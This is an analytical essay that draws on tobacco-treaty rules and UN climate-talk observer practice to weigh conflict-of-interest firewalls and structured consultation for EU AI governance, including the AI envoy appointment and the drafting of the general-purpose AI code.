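Campaigners who want fossil-fuel companies out of the climate talks usually cite tobacco as the precedent. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty with 183 Parties, has been in force since 2005. Article 5.3 obliges governments to protect their tobacco-control policies from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law. The article doesn't specify how, so the Parties adopted guidelines in 2008.

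### What the tobacco guidelines require

The guidelines rest on the principle that the tobacco industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. They therefore advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when regulating them requires it, and preferably in public. They also advise against accepting policies that the industry drafted or helped draft, or voluntary codes that it offers in place of binding rules. Under the guidelines, governments should also keep industry employees off the bodies that set tobacco policy and out of delegations to the treaty's conferences. The recommendations cover state-owned tobacco companies too.

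Officials can still get information from tobacco companies without letting them help decide what to do with it. Under the guidelines, governments should require the companies to report on matters such as production, revenue, marketing and lobbying.

The treaty's conferences apply some of these principles to admission. Organisations seeking observer status must have aims in line with the treaty, and governments decide on their applications. They declined to admit Interpol, the international police organisation, after it accepted €15 million from Philip Morris International. Industry staff could still attend as members of the public, so governments closed some sessions to the public and sometimes to journalists. In 2018 they introduced declarations of interest for participants outside government delegations. They also agreed that governments should bear the guidelines in mind when choosing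 delegates, but each government still chooses its own.

### How well governments comply

Government delegations are the firewall's weak point. In 2017 Reuters reported, based on internal Philip Morris documents, that the company had campaigned to weaken the treaty by lobbying governments at home. Trade, finance and agriculture officials tend to be more open to the industry's arguments than health officials are, and Reuters found that the number of delegates from outside health ministries had grown from a few dozen in 2006 to more than 100 in 2014. During the 2016 conference in Delhi, the firewall kept company staff out of the building, but they lobbied from a hotel in the city.

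Compliance within countries is also uneven. Fooks, Smith and colleagues studied governments' own reports in 2017 and found that few had fully put the guidelines into practice. Civil-society groups score their own countries for the Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index. The 2023 edition covered 90 countries, and more had worsened than improved since the previous edition. That year Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, found maladministration at the European Commission because it had not applied strict transparency rules on tobacco lobbying across all its departments. The treaty's secretariat was still warning governments about industry interference before the treaty's conference in Geneva in November 2025.

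Áron Suba, who leads climate advocacy at Transparency International, argues that the tobacco rules show that strong safeguards can work. They do show that a treaty can exclude a legal industry from its meetings and still function, but it is harder to show that this has improved public health. A 2019 BMJ study by Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that the treaty had sped up the fall in global cigarette consumption. The study tested the whole treaty rather than Article 5.3, so the firewall may have helped in ways that don't show up in global totals.

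### The accountability framework for climate talks

The UN climate convention has nothing like Article 5.3. Suba (2026), in *Why COP31 must break free from fossil fuel influence*, points out that the UNFCCC has no formal conflict-of-interest policy for fossil-fuel participation. Kick Big Polluters Out and its allies want governments to adopt an "accountability framework" that would define conflicts of interest for the whole UNFCCC process, limit the role of organisations with such conflicts, and end their sponsorship of COPs. Elisa Morgera, the UN special rapporteur on climate change, called in 2025 for systems to prevent the fossil-fuel industry from interfering in the talks.

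A COP host could adopt some conflict-of-interest rules for its own staff and contracts without a new UN rule, though they would lapse when the next host took over. Before COP31, Suba asked the Turkish and Australian organisers to publish their full team lists, disclose all funding and partnerships, release summaries of their meetings with outside groups, and refuse sponsors and consultancies with ties to high-polluting industries.

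A permanent framework is much harder to adopt because it would need consensus, and a government that owns an oil company could block it. The United States, the EU and Australia have also been obstacles, resisting a conflict-of-interest rule when Ecuador and other developing countries pressed for one in Bonn in 2016 and 2017.

Opponents of a rule can also cite the convention, which encourages the widest participation in the process, including by non-governmental organisations. Article 7 lets any qualified body attend as an observer unless at least a third of the Parties present object. Governments could agree to interpret "qualified" more narrowly, but they would first have to agree on whom to exclude.

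A rule excluding fossil fuel interests from the climate talks would have to specify whether it covers wind companies with gas-trading businesses and associations with one oil company among their members. The campaign coalition Kick Big Polluters Out (KBPO) can include a doubtful case in its count of lobbyists and explain why, but a UN official who refuses someone a badge needs a definition that will withstand an appeal. Tobacco is simpler because few tobacco companies also sell an alternative to smoking that health ministries want, although the companies now say vapes are one.

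Even a strict rule for observers would miss many of the people campaigners worry about, because governments issued about half of the badges in KBPO's count for COP31. To cover them, the framework would have to limit whom a government may bring, which many governments regard as their own decision.

### EU delegations without a rule

The European Commission comes closest to operating a climate firewall. It has included no fossil-fuel representatives in its delegation for three COPs in a row but, according to Sabido, refuses to make this its official position for future conferences.

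The Commission's example has had little effect on the EU's member states. Sabido found that fifteen of them gave 327 places to fossil-fuel representatives between COP28 and COP30. Sabido wrote up the findings for the Fossil Free Politics coalition, which asked Italy, France and Belgium before COP31 to stop giving places to fossil-fuel representatives, including on overflow badges.

The three governments responded differently. France cut its number from 22 at COP30 to 17, but TotalEnergies still had four people in the delegation, including its chief executive, and the gas company ENGIE also had four. Belgium left out ENGIE and the gas-network company Fluxys but invited five people from Jan de Nul, a marine engineering company that had recently agreed to work on a gas project off Mozambique. Italy increased its number from 12 to 50, including the chief international lobbyist of the oil company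 Eni and seven people from the gas and electricity company Edison.

The coalition's figures do not support its headline that the EU brought fewer lobbyists to COP31. Three member states brought 72, while all EU delegations together had brought 84 to COP30. The EU total therefore fell only if the other 24 member states and the Commission brought fewer than 12, and the coalition does not give their number. The combined figure for Italy and France almost doubled, from 34 to 67.

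Judging by these numbers, voluntary exclusion seems to depend mostly on how much the government concerned stands to lose by it. The Commission does not own an oil company, so it can fairly easily leave the industry out of its delegation. This is harder for Italy and France, because the Italian state is Eni's largest shareholder and the French state is ENGIE's. A change of government or of energy prices can also reverse an unwritten practice.

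Partial exclusion also leaves company staff other ways to attend. Edison belongs to the French state company EDF but came with Italy's delegation, which shows how a company group can have links to more than one delegation. Edison's business is in Italy, so this does not mean that France had turned it away. Staff whom every European government refused could still come with a trade association or as guests of the host.

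It is also unclear how much the guests affected Europe's position. The EU held out at COP31 for a text that mentioned fossil fuels, even though one of its largest members had brought 50 people from that industry. A ban on such guests would be easier to defend as a way to protect trust in the delegation than as a proven way to change the outcome.

### Four firewalls for AI

"Keep the companies out" can mean several things in AI governance, and the tobacco guidelines have a counterpart for each.

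| Companies stay out of | What they could still do | Tobacco counterpart | AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum | Lobby elsewhere and answer written requests | No industry staff in delegations | AI summits |
| The drafting | Attend, comment and give evidence | No policy drafted by or with the industry | JTC 21 and the code of practice |
| Advisory posts | Give advice openly as companies | No industry employees on policy bodies | The EU's AI envoy |
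| Contracts to support the regulator | Bid for other public work | No contracts for bidders with conflicts of interest | The code's contractors |

Officials lose less from a firewall when they can get the information they need from sources other than industry. Several governments have set up institutes to study advanced AI, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Their staff can test a model and tell a minister whether a company's account of it is plausible. But the institutes have depended largely on agreements with developers for access to unreleased models.

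Independence from the industry is also a matter of degree. Institutes recruit from AI companies because those companies employ many of the best specialists, and some recruits will want to go back. The tobacco guidelines deal with a similar problem by having officials declare past jobs in the industry and any plans to take one. The AI Act has a stricter rule for the AI Office's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of AI providers. The panel advises the office and can warn it about systemic risks, so EU law already keeps companies off one influential body without depriving officials of technical advice.

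### Keeping companies out of the forum

A summit without companies could still produce a declaration, but not pledges like those made at Seoul.

Under the tobacco guidelines, governments would refuse many such pledges. The White House Accord, which a company executive reportedly drafted, is close to what the guidelines warn against. The Seoul commitments are a harder case because they may have reduced the pressure for legislation, but California has since made safety frameworks compulsory for large developers. A government that refused voluntary pledges in 2024 would have gone without the frameworks, and for a while it would have had no law either.

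Barring companies from a summit would also do little about lobbying in capitals, because chief executives who can telephone ministers can lobby without attending. Zuckerberg, for example, did not need a summit to promote the Accord.

Government institutes could replace companies in giving ministers technical briefings, but they could not sign pledges on companies' behalf. It would therefore make more sense to admit companies to the sessions where they make pledges and keep them out of those where governments settle the declaration. If outside guests attend a leaders' session, the host could admit executives and civil society under the same rule, which India did not do on the day Modi spoke.

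### Keeping companies out of the drafting

The code of practice formally had a firewall of this kind, since independent experts wrote the text. But excluding companies from the drafting makes little difference if they can still discuss each draft privately with the drafters.

A stricter version would let companies submit evidence and comments only in writing, or in meetings that other participants can follow. This would slow officials down somewhat, since an engineer can clear up in a conversation a misunderstanding that might otherwise take two rounds of comments. Officials could still get the facts, because the AI Office can demand them, as health ministries can demand sales figures from tobacco companies.

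This firewall would be harder to build at JTC 21. Company employees help write the standards there, and if they left, the work could fall further behind unless public money paid for replacements. Government institutes could provide some of the replacements, but their work on the most advanced models is only partly relevant to JTC 21's standards for high-risk systems.

The European Commission has rejected a ban on conflicts of interest there. The European Ombudsman requested greater transparency in November, but that would not stop company employees from drafting.

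It might be workable to have company experts explain what is technically possible, while people without a stake write the clauses that decide how much risk is acceptable or whether a product passes. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, for example, engineers from large companies were well placed to say how firms manage AI projects, but they had no special authority on whether a company may weigh harm to people's rights against lost profit. This narrower rule would be harder to apply to clauses that mix technical questions with such judgments, such as a test method that also determines which products pass.

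If a firewall covered only the drafters, lobbying would probably move to the national standards bodies, which vote on the finished text. To have much effect on the vote, the firewall would also have to cover the national committees, but it would then exclude most of the people who now work on the standards.

### Keeping company officials out of advisory posts

In June 2026 the European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Snabe chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, a German industrial group with a large stake in the AI market. He is to advise Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen and write a report with recommendations. According to the Commission's *Commission appoints Jim Hagemann Snabe as Special Envoy for Industrial Artificial Intelligence*, the post is unpaid and covers data centres, chips, large language models and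 cloud services, among other subjects.

Four groups, including Corporate Europe Observatory and Transparency International EU, wrote to the European Commission on 10 June asking it to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy. Their letter, *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (The Good Lobby, 2026), quotes the Commission's rule that a commissioner who appoints a special adviser must ensure that the adviser's new duties do not conflict with any outside activities. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that 41 centre-left members of the European Parliament also raised concerns. The Commission lists the envoy's contract as starting on 16 June.

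The Commission said it had assessed Snabe's interests thoroughly before the appointment and found no conflict. Snabe agreed to suspend his positions on the advisory board of Google Cloud and the board of the software company C3.ai, but he was still chair of Siemens in August. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) also lists board seats at Bloom Energy, which supplies on-site power to data centres, and at the investment company Temasek. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory said that Snabe owned millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies.

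It is hard to see why a seat on a Google Cloud advisory board had to be suspended when the Siemens chairmanship did not. The Commission may have had a good reason, but it has not published one. In August it told members of the European Parliament that it could not release documents from its assessment because of privacy concerns, according to *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* (Borak, 2026). Privacy might justify withholding the size of a shareholding, but it is a weaker reason for not explaining which conflicts officials considered and how they dealt with them.

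Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the role concerned industrial use and innovation rather than legislation, according to Padovanews' *Hagemann Snabe’s Influence on EU Policy*. The Commission's announcement describes a wider remit that includes helping to keep innovation and the EU's "legislative framework" coherent. Siemens has a direct interest in that framework. Haeck (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*, reported that the appointment came weeks after Siemens had helped secure a rollback of EU AI rules.

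On 10 September the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry. She first asked the Commission to answer the groups' letter, which it had not done, according to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026). By November her office's case page, *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), listed the handling of conflicts of interest and a lack of transparency among the issues. This suggests that she is examining the appointment itself as well as the missing reply.

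The Ombudsman does not seem to have published a decision by early December 2026. Snabe's term ends on 31 March 2027, so he may have delivered his report before she reaches one. Even a finding against the Commission would not remove him, because she can recommend a remedy but not impose it.

In 2021, Friends of the Earth Europe and two other groups complained about Nathalie Tocci, a special adviser to the EU's foreign-policy chief who sat on Eni's board. In *Decision in case 724/2021/AMF*, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, wrote that she had consistently called for robust rules on special advisers' outside interests.

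The Commission said that Snabe's experience was not immediately available to the same extent among its own staff. This is a serious argument, since few officials have run a large technology business. But the Commission could hear from him without making him an adviser. As chair of Siemens, he could give evidence in public, and a competitor or a trade union could then answer it. The adviser post gives him a chance to write the recommendations himself, and they would carry the Commission's authority.

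A ban on advisers with current posts or large shareholdings in the industry would still leave retired executives and academics to choose from, but fewer people would accept the role. Special advisers work only about 25 days a year on average, according to the European Commission, and few executives would give up a board seat for that. The Commission could instead pay someone to do the job full time.

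Government AI institutes would be only a partial substitute, because they know more about the safety of advanced models than about how factories use AI. Applied research centres know more about factories, but many get some of their income from industrial companies. If Siemens were barred from advisory posts, it would still have plenty of other ways to reach officials. It spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to The Good Lobby (2026). A ban would therefore reduce its access only slightly, while removing an obvious reason to doubt the Commission's advice.

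### Keeping conflicted firms out of support contracts

The Commission's contract with BlackRock tested this last kind of firewall. In 2020 the Commission hired a division of the asset manager to study how EU banking rules should account for environmental, social and governance risks. BlackRock invests heavily in banks and fossil-fuel companies, so it had an interest in the rules that might follow. It had also bid low, at about €280,000.

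Keating reports in *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor* that O'Reilly concluded the Commission had not adequately considered the conflict of interest, and called on it to update its guidelines for such contracts. She said BlackRock's low price could look like part of a strategy to gain influence over the rules. But she blamed the EU's vague procurement law as well as the officials, and did not find maladministration.

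The complaint had more effect on later rules than on the contract, which went ahead. The Commission published BlackRock's study in 2021. When the EU revised its financial regulation in 2024, it defined "professional conflicting interests", which gives officials a clearer basis for rejecting a bidder whose other work could affect its impartiality.

The firms that supported the drafting of the AI code also raised a conflict-of-interest question, because they all had commercial ties to model providers. The regulator would lose very little knowledge by imposing a firewall on this work. Collecting questions for a meeting or summarising comments takes care and some understanding of AI, but a firm doesn't need Microsoft or Google as a client to do it well. Civil servants could also do the work.

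Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid in contracts to test models, because the firms that know how to do this may also want work from developers or need their permission to study unreleased systems. Government institutes are a better alternative here than for most other tasks, because testing advanced models is their job. Where an institute lacks the capacity, the regulator could require a contractor to take no work from developers whose models it tests, during the contract and for a period afterwards. The regulator would probably have to pay more, as the contractor would be giving up its most obvious customers.

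A ban on conflicted contractors would not push lobbying into national capitals, because summarising comments was never an official lobbying channel. But the ban would have to apply before the work begins. O'Reilly published her findings on BlackRock about eight months after the Commission awarded the contract, and the complaint about the code's contractors came when most of the drafting was over. A regulator can choose another bidder if it checks bidders' clients and owners at the tender stage. Replacing a doubtful contractor after a complaint may mean missing its deadline.

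## Structured consultation

The UN climate talks already have fixed rules on how outside groups take part. An organisation applies once for observer status, usually joins one of nine groups called constituencies, receives a limited number of badges for each COP and gets a share of the speaking time. Under these rules, business has no better position than trade unions or farmers, but governments can bring company staff to a COP without using this system.

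### How the UNFCCC organises observers

To become an observer, an organisation must have legal personality, be non-profit and be competent in matters the climate convention covers. Because of the non-profit rule, oil companies come through trade associations instead of registering under their own names. The secretariat assessed 354 applications in time for COP30, of which 125 succeeded, bringing the total to 4,081 organisations. About 1,250 more were waiting in March 2026, according to UNFCCC figures. UNFCCC's *How to obtain observer status* warns that an answer can take several years, and in some cases six or seven.

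Once admitted, an organisation keeps its status almost permanently, even if it stops meeting the criteria, according to UNFCCC's *Admission and Registration*. This favours long-established trade associations and NGOs over newer groups. It also invites abuse. Some people have obtained badges through organisations that no longer exist, and a few organisations have sold theirs. UNFCCC's *Observer organizations at COP 30* still warned about observers selling packages that promised a place at the conference.

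The nine constituencies cover business and industry, environmental groups, researchers, trade unions, farmers, Indigenous peoples, local governments, women and gender, and youth. Each runs itself, passes on information, proposes speakers and hands out tickets for meetings with limited space. The secretariat reserves one seat per constituency in negotiation meetings that observers may attend, so business gets one of the nine seats however many companies its associations represent.

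A constituency's representative may not speak for most of its members. Two networks represent the environmental groups, but 82% of the environmental organisations at COP26 belonged to neither, according to a UNFCCC background note.

Badge quotas depend on total demand, the size of the venue and whether an organisation has wasted badges before. For COP30, about 2,400 organisations nominated more than 39,000 people for 9,500 places, according to UNFCCC's *Quota allocation* (2025). That averages about four places each, but the International Chamber of Commerce had 148 people there and the International Emissions Trading Association had 60. Some of them may have used the same badge on different days, which the rules allow, but the quotas clearly do not make delegations equal.

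Observers made 136 statements in plenary meetings during 2024 and 2025. They can also respond to calls for written views, which the secretariat publishes. The body that supervises the Paris Agreement's carbon market received 495 submissions in those two years, many of them from observers. Governments do not have to respond to these statements or submissions. At each COP the constituencies also hold an open dialogue with governments, whose results have "persuasive value only".

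### What the 2022 review changed

After observers complained about poor access at COP26, the UNFCCC's executive secretary ordered a review. The secretariat held 20 focus groups in 2022 with 157 representatives of observer organisations and collected about 300 proposals. The UNFCCC's final report lists eleven of these as carried out in time for COP27. Three were precautions against COVID-19, and the others included more livestreaming, wider translation and a handbook for observers. These other measures help newcomers follow a COP but don't affect whom governments listen to.

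The review probably also helped bring about the 2023 disclosure rule. It included workshops in December 2022 on transparency of participation, and the secretariat required participants to state their affiliation starting with the next COP.

Larger proposals have moved slowly. Participants suggested issuing separate badges to people following the negotiations and people attending other events, and creating a way to withdraw observer status. In June 2026, governments were still discussing how to cope with the number of observers. Under the UNFCCC's draft conclusions from Bonn, views would be due by 31 March 2027 and a paper would set out options.

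Conflicts of interest came up in the focus groups on representation, where discussion was sometimes polarised. Some participants wanted the UNFCCC to flag or restrict observers whose interests conflict with the convention's aim, while others thought this would break the principle of inclusiveness. Business and industry supplied 13 of the 48 participants in these groups, more than any other constituency, but no more than four in the groups on any other topic. This attendance broke no rules, but anyone designing a consultation should expect an industry to concentrate on the sessions that could restrict it.

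The participants agreed that only governments could change the admission rules. For the same reason, the secretariat treated a cap on the size of government delegations as outside the review. It also ruled out paying for observers to attend, because governments had repeatedly declined to set up a trust fund for this. Neither developed nor developing countries had supported the idea.

### How company staff bypass the system

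At COP30, 11,072 people held observer badges and 16,506 held Party or overflow badges, so the quotas and constituencies covered only about 40% of these participants. The secretariat also allocates space to governments first. It estimates how many delegates they will bring, keeps some places free for late additions and divides the rest among observers. A government that fills its overflow badges with business guests may leave less room for NGOs.

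By Sabido's count, Italy brought 50 fossil-fuel guests to COP31, about twelve times the average observer organisation's quota at COP30. These guests did not need to join a constituency or share its one seat.

The draft conclusions from Bonn set no limit on governments' overflow badges. They refer to an earlier invitation for governments to consider how these badges affect crowding, hotel prices and observers' participation.

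Equal seats also do not guarantee equal influence, as Lund's study of the carbon-market talks suggests.

### The Commission's rules for expert groups

The European Commission takes advice from hundreds of expert groups, and since 2016 a single set of rules has covered them. Corporate Europe Observatory wants similar rules for JTC 21. The European Commission's *Establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) binds every Commission department. Its main requirements concern four things:

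- **A public register**, which has existed since 2005, lists each group, its task and its members.
- **Declarations of interest** are compulsory for people who sit as independent experts.
- **Balanced membership** is an aim when the Commission chooses members, but the rules set no fixed ratio.
- **Agendas and minutes** go on the register, with exceptions for confidential matters.

The rules distinguish independent experts from members who openly represent an interest. A company such as Microsoft could join as an organisation, alongside trade unions and NGOs, even though its employees could not sit as independent experts. This weakens the Commission's argument that the rules would exclude AI providers from JTC 21 because of their conflicts of interest.

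A rule on balanced membership would be harder to transfer to JTC 21. The Commission chooses the members of its own groups, but national standards bodies choose JTC 21's experts, and each of those bodies would have to accept the rule. Publishing a register of members and minutes would need much less cooperation.

The rules have drawn criticism even where they apply. ALTER-EU's *How to improve troubled 'Expert Groups'* (2016) had called for members who represent interests to be evenly balanced between economic and non-economic interests. After the Commission adopted the rules, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament criticised the lack of a firm commitment to balance in *European Commission reforms expert groups*. It also objected that an expert group's deliberations would stay secret unless a majority of its members voted to open them.

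Departments had until the end of 2016 to comply. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Summary and recommendations* (2017) reports that corporate interests still dominated important groups among the ten checked soon afterwards. That was early to judge the reform, and the organisation was campaigning for stricter rules. Emily O'Reilly, then European Ombudsman, had opened an inquiry in 2014, before the reform. She found significant room for improvement in the transparency of the groups' work and recommended changes that would let the public learn whose views had influenced the Commission. In November 2017, according to the European Commission, she found that the new rules had made the system more robust, inclusive and transparent.

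### Evidence on balance rules and funding

Changing a quota changes who attends. Before COP29, the UNFCCC adjusted its formula to give more places to groups from poorer countries. Climate Home News reported that a Caribbean organisation that usually got three badges received six, while a US-led delegation that usually got about twelve received two.

Overall, people from Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and a few other rich countries made up 73% of observers at COP26 and 37% at COP30. Nearly all of the difference went to Latin America and the Caribbean, whose share rose from 8% to 43% when Brazil was the host. Africa's share fell from 8% to 7%. The nearby venue probably mattered at least as much as the new formula.

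These figures describe nationality, so they don't show whether business lost places to other groups. No one seems to have shown that the new mix of observers changed a COP decision. Many participants in the 2022 review felt that their contributions had no real effect.

Access is also of limited use to a group that can't afford to keep attending. Research cited by the UNFCCC found that about 65% of observer organisations attend only one session and more than 75% attend no more than two. The secretariat has had no money for extra training. Large trade associations can send the same people year after year, who get to know the procedure and the negotiators.

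At JTC 21, a task group on inclusiveness tries to involve more of civil society. In April 2025 it helped run an online workshop where invited organisations heard from the editors of the risk-management standard and gave their views. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that a draft of that standard had gone to a ballot by the committee's plenary meeting three weeks later. The workshop gave outsiders rare access to the editors of a confidential text, but it came late in the drafting, and the newsletter mentions no change resulting from it.

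The same plenary heard reports from consumer, trade-union and small-business organisations, but their presence did not keep large technology companies' preferred text off the agenda. Those companies had promoted ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, and the plenary agreed to hold a ballot on adopting it directly as a European standard. The ballot does not reverse the companies' earlier defeat, because JTC 21 is writing a separate quality-management standard for the AI Act.

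Money from the European AI & Society Fund has had a more visible effect on participation. In February 2025 it allowed the consumer body ANEC to set up a task force of nine consumer professionals from eight countries, whom ANEC is training to join the national mirror committees. Nine people will not end industry's majorities on these committees, but they could still matter, because a committee that seeks consensus has to deal with an informed objection even if only one member raises it. There is no evidence yet that they have changed a standard.

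The evidence that funding helps people attend is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes decisions. Funding may be necessary, but it does not address a company's ability to lobby elsewhere.

### The code of practice under fixed rules

The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good test of structured consultation because its drafting combined open written comments with closed workshops for model providers. While investigating expert groups as European Ombudsman, O'Reilly said a formal system was clearly preferable to a growing number of ad hoc task forces and working groups that escape the rules. The code's working groups, created to write a single document, look much like the bodies she described.

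The AI Office could have run the process under four rules: all participants would have received each draft on the same day, the AI Office would have published minutes of the provider workshops, civil society would have met the chairs before the first draft, and the chairs would have explained every major change.

| Stage | What happened | Under the four rules |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Providers met the chairs | Civil society also meets them, and minutes of the provider workshop appear within a week |
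| November and December 2024 | First and second drafts | The second draft comes with reasons for each major change |
| March 2025 | Third draft | The same, with minutes of the latest provider workshops already public |
| April to early July 2025 | No published draft, though a few US companies reportedly saw the text | Everyone sees a new draft on the same day, or nobody does |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | Final code, with reasons for changes since the last draft |

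The same-day rule would have mattered most in the last stage. If Nemitz and Oueslati are right that a few US companies saw the latest text, the rule would have ended that advantage. The rule alone would not have required another public draft, because the AI Office could have complied by showing the text to nobody. In that case, rights-holders would still have learned only in July that the measure on third-party datasets had been removed.

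A fourth draft would have given them a chance to object. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third draft. If a fourth had come out on 1 June with the same comment period, the chairs would have had about three weeks to deal with the comments before the final code was published on 10 July. If the text was not ready by June, a fourth draft would have delayed the final code, and the AI Act's duties for providers applied from 2 August.

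Another round of consultation might not have helped the industry's critics on every point. The final text partly restored the protection against discrimination, and companies could have used a fourth draft to attack that protection. Extra rounds also favour participants with enough staff to respond to every draft.

If minutes of the January workshop had been published, writers' organisations could have seen any request for a lighter duty on datasets and answered it before the third draft appeared in March. Writing the minutes would have taken staff time but would not necessarily have delayed a draft.

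The loss of candour is harder to estimate. The minutes could have named any company that asked for a change to the text and recorded technical problems, such as a risk that a company could not yet measure, without names. Even so, some providers would probably have said less in the workshops and more in private meetings.

The AI Office should not have let participants decide whether to publish. The Greens criticised the default in expert groups, which requires a majority of members to vote for openness. In a workshop made up only of providers, that rule would have given them a veto.

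The chairs could easily have met with civil society groups early on. Six weeks passed between the opening meeting and the first draft, and the chairs met with the providers in that time. The groups could have explained which risks they wanted the code to cover before the chairs committed to a structure.

But a single early meeting would not have protected civil society's gains from later changes. The first draft already listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, and the chairs later weakened that provision. Civil society would have needed a meeting in every round, as the providers had.

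The AI Office would also have had to choose whom to invite, since hundreds of organisations took part and a small meeting has room for perhaps twenty. It could have copied the UNFCCC's constituency system and asked rights-holders, consumer groups, academics and others to pick their own representatives. The risk, as in the UNFCCC's environmental constituency, is that the best-organised networks end up speaking for many groups that never joined them. Publishing the invitees' names and changing some of the invitees each round would have reduced this risk.

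Access alone would not have been enough for groups with few staff. Funding one full-time analyst at each of ten organisations, at an assumed €100,000 a year per analyst, would have cost about €830,000 over ten months. That is less than the €1.37 million a year that the Commission gives ANEC for all its standards work. To avoid rewarding friendly groups, the Commission could have let an independent panel choose the recipients.

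Requiring the chairs to give **reasons for major changes** would have made it harder to present a weaker duty as a simplification. When "reasonable efforts" replaced due diligence on datasets, the chairs would have had to say that the duty was lighter and explain why. On discrimination, they could have set out their reading of the AI Act, and critics could have challenged it in the next round.

The chairs received more than 300 written responses to each of the first two drafts. Thirteen experts would have needed a long time to answer every point, but only days to explain perhaps twenty major changes. The IPCC goes further and publishes reviewers' comments on its drafts with the authors' replies.

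A written reason may not be the real one. If the chairs softened a measure because they feared that a large company would refuse to sign, they would probably give a legal or technical reason instead. Others could at least test that reason, and a weak one would attract attention.

None of the four rules would have covered a company's private meeting with a commissioner. The Commission publishes the date and subject of such meetings, but not what the company asked for. It could have required a summary of every conversation about the draft. In many of its rule-making proceedings, the US Federal Communications Commission requires anyone who lobbies officials in private to file an account of the meeting. Such a rule would have covered Google's complaint to the European Commission in January 2025 that other participants outweighed model developers.

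Even that rule would have applied only to contact with the Commission, so it would not have covered the papers that Google and Microsoft sent to member states. The US government sent its objections to the code directly to the Commission, but an EU consultation procedure can't require it to reveal which companies it had spoken to. Meta's threat not to sign was already public, so no rule on openness could have removed the pressure it created.
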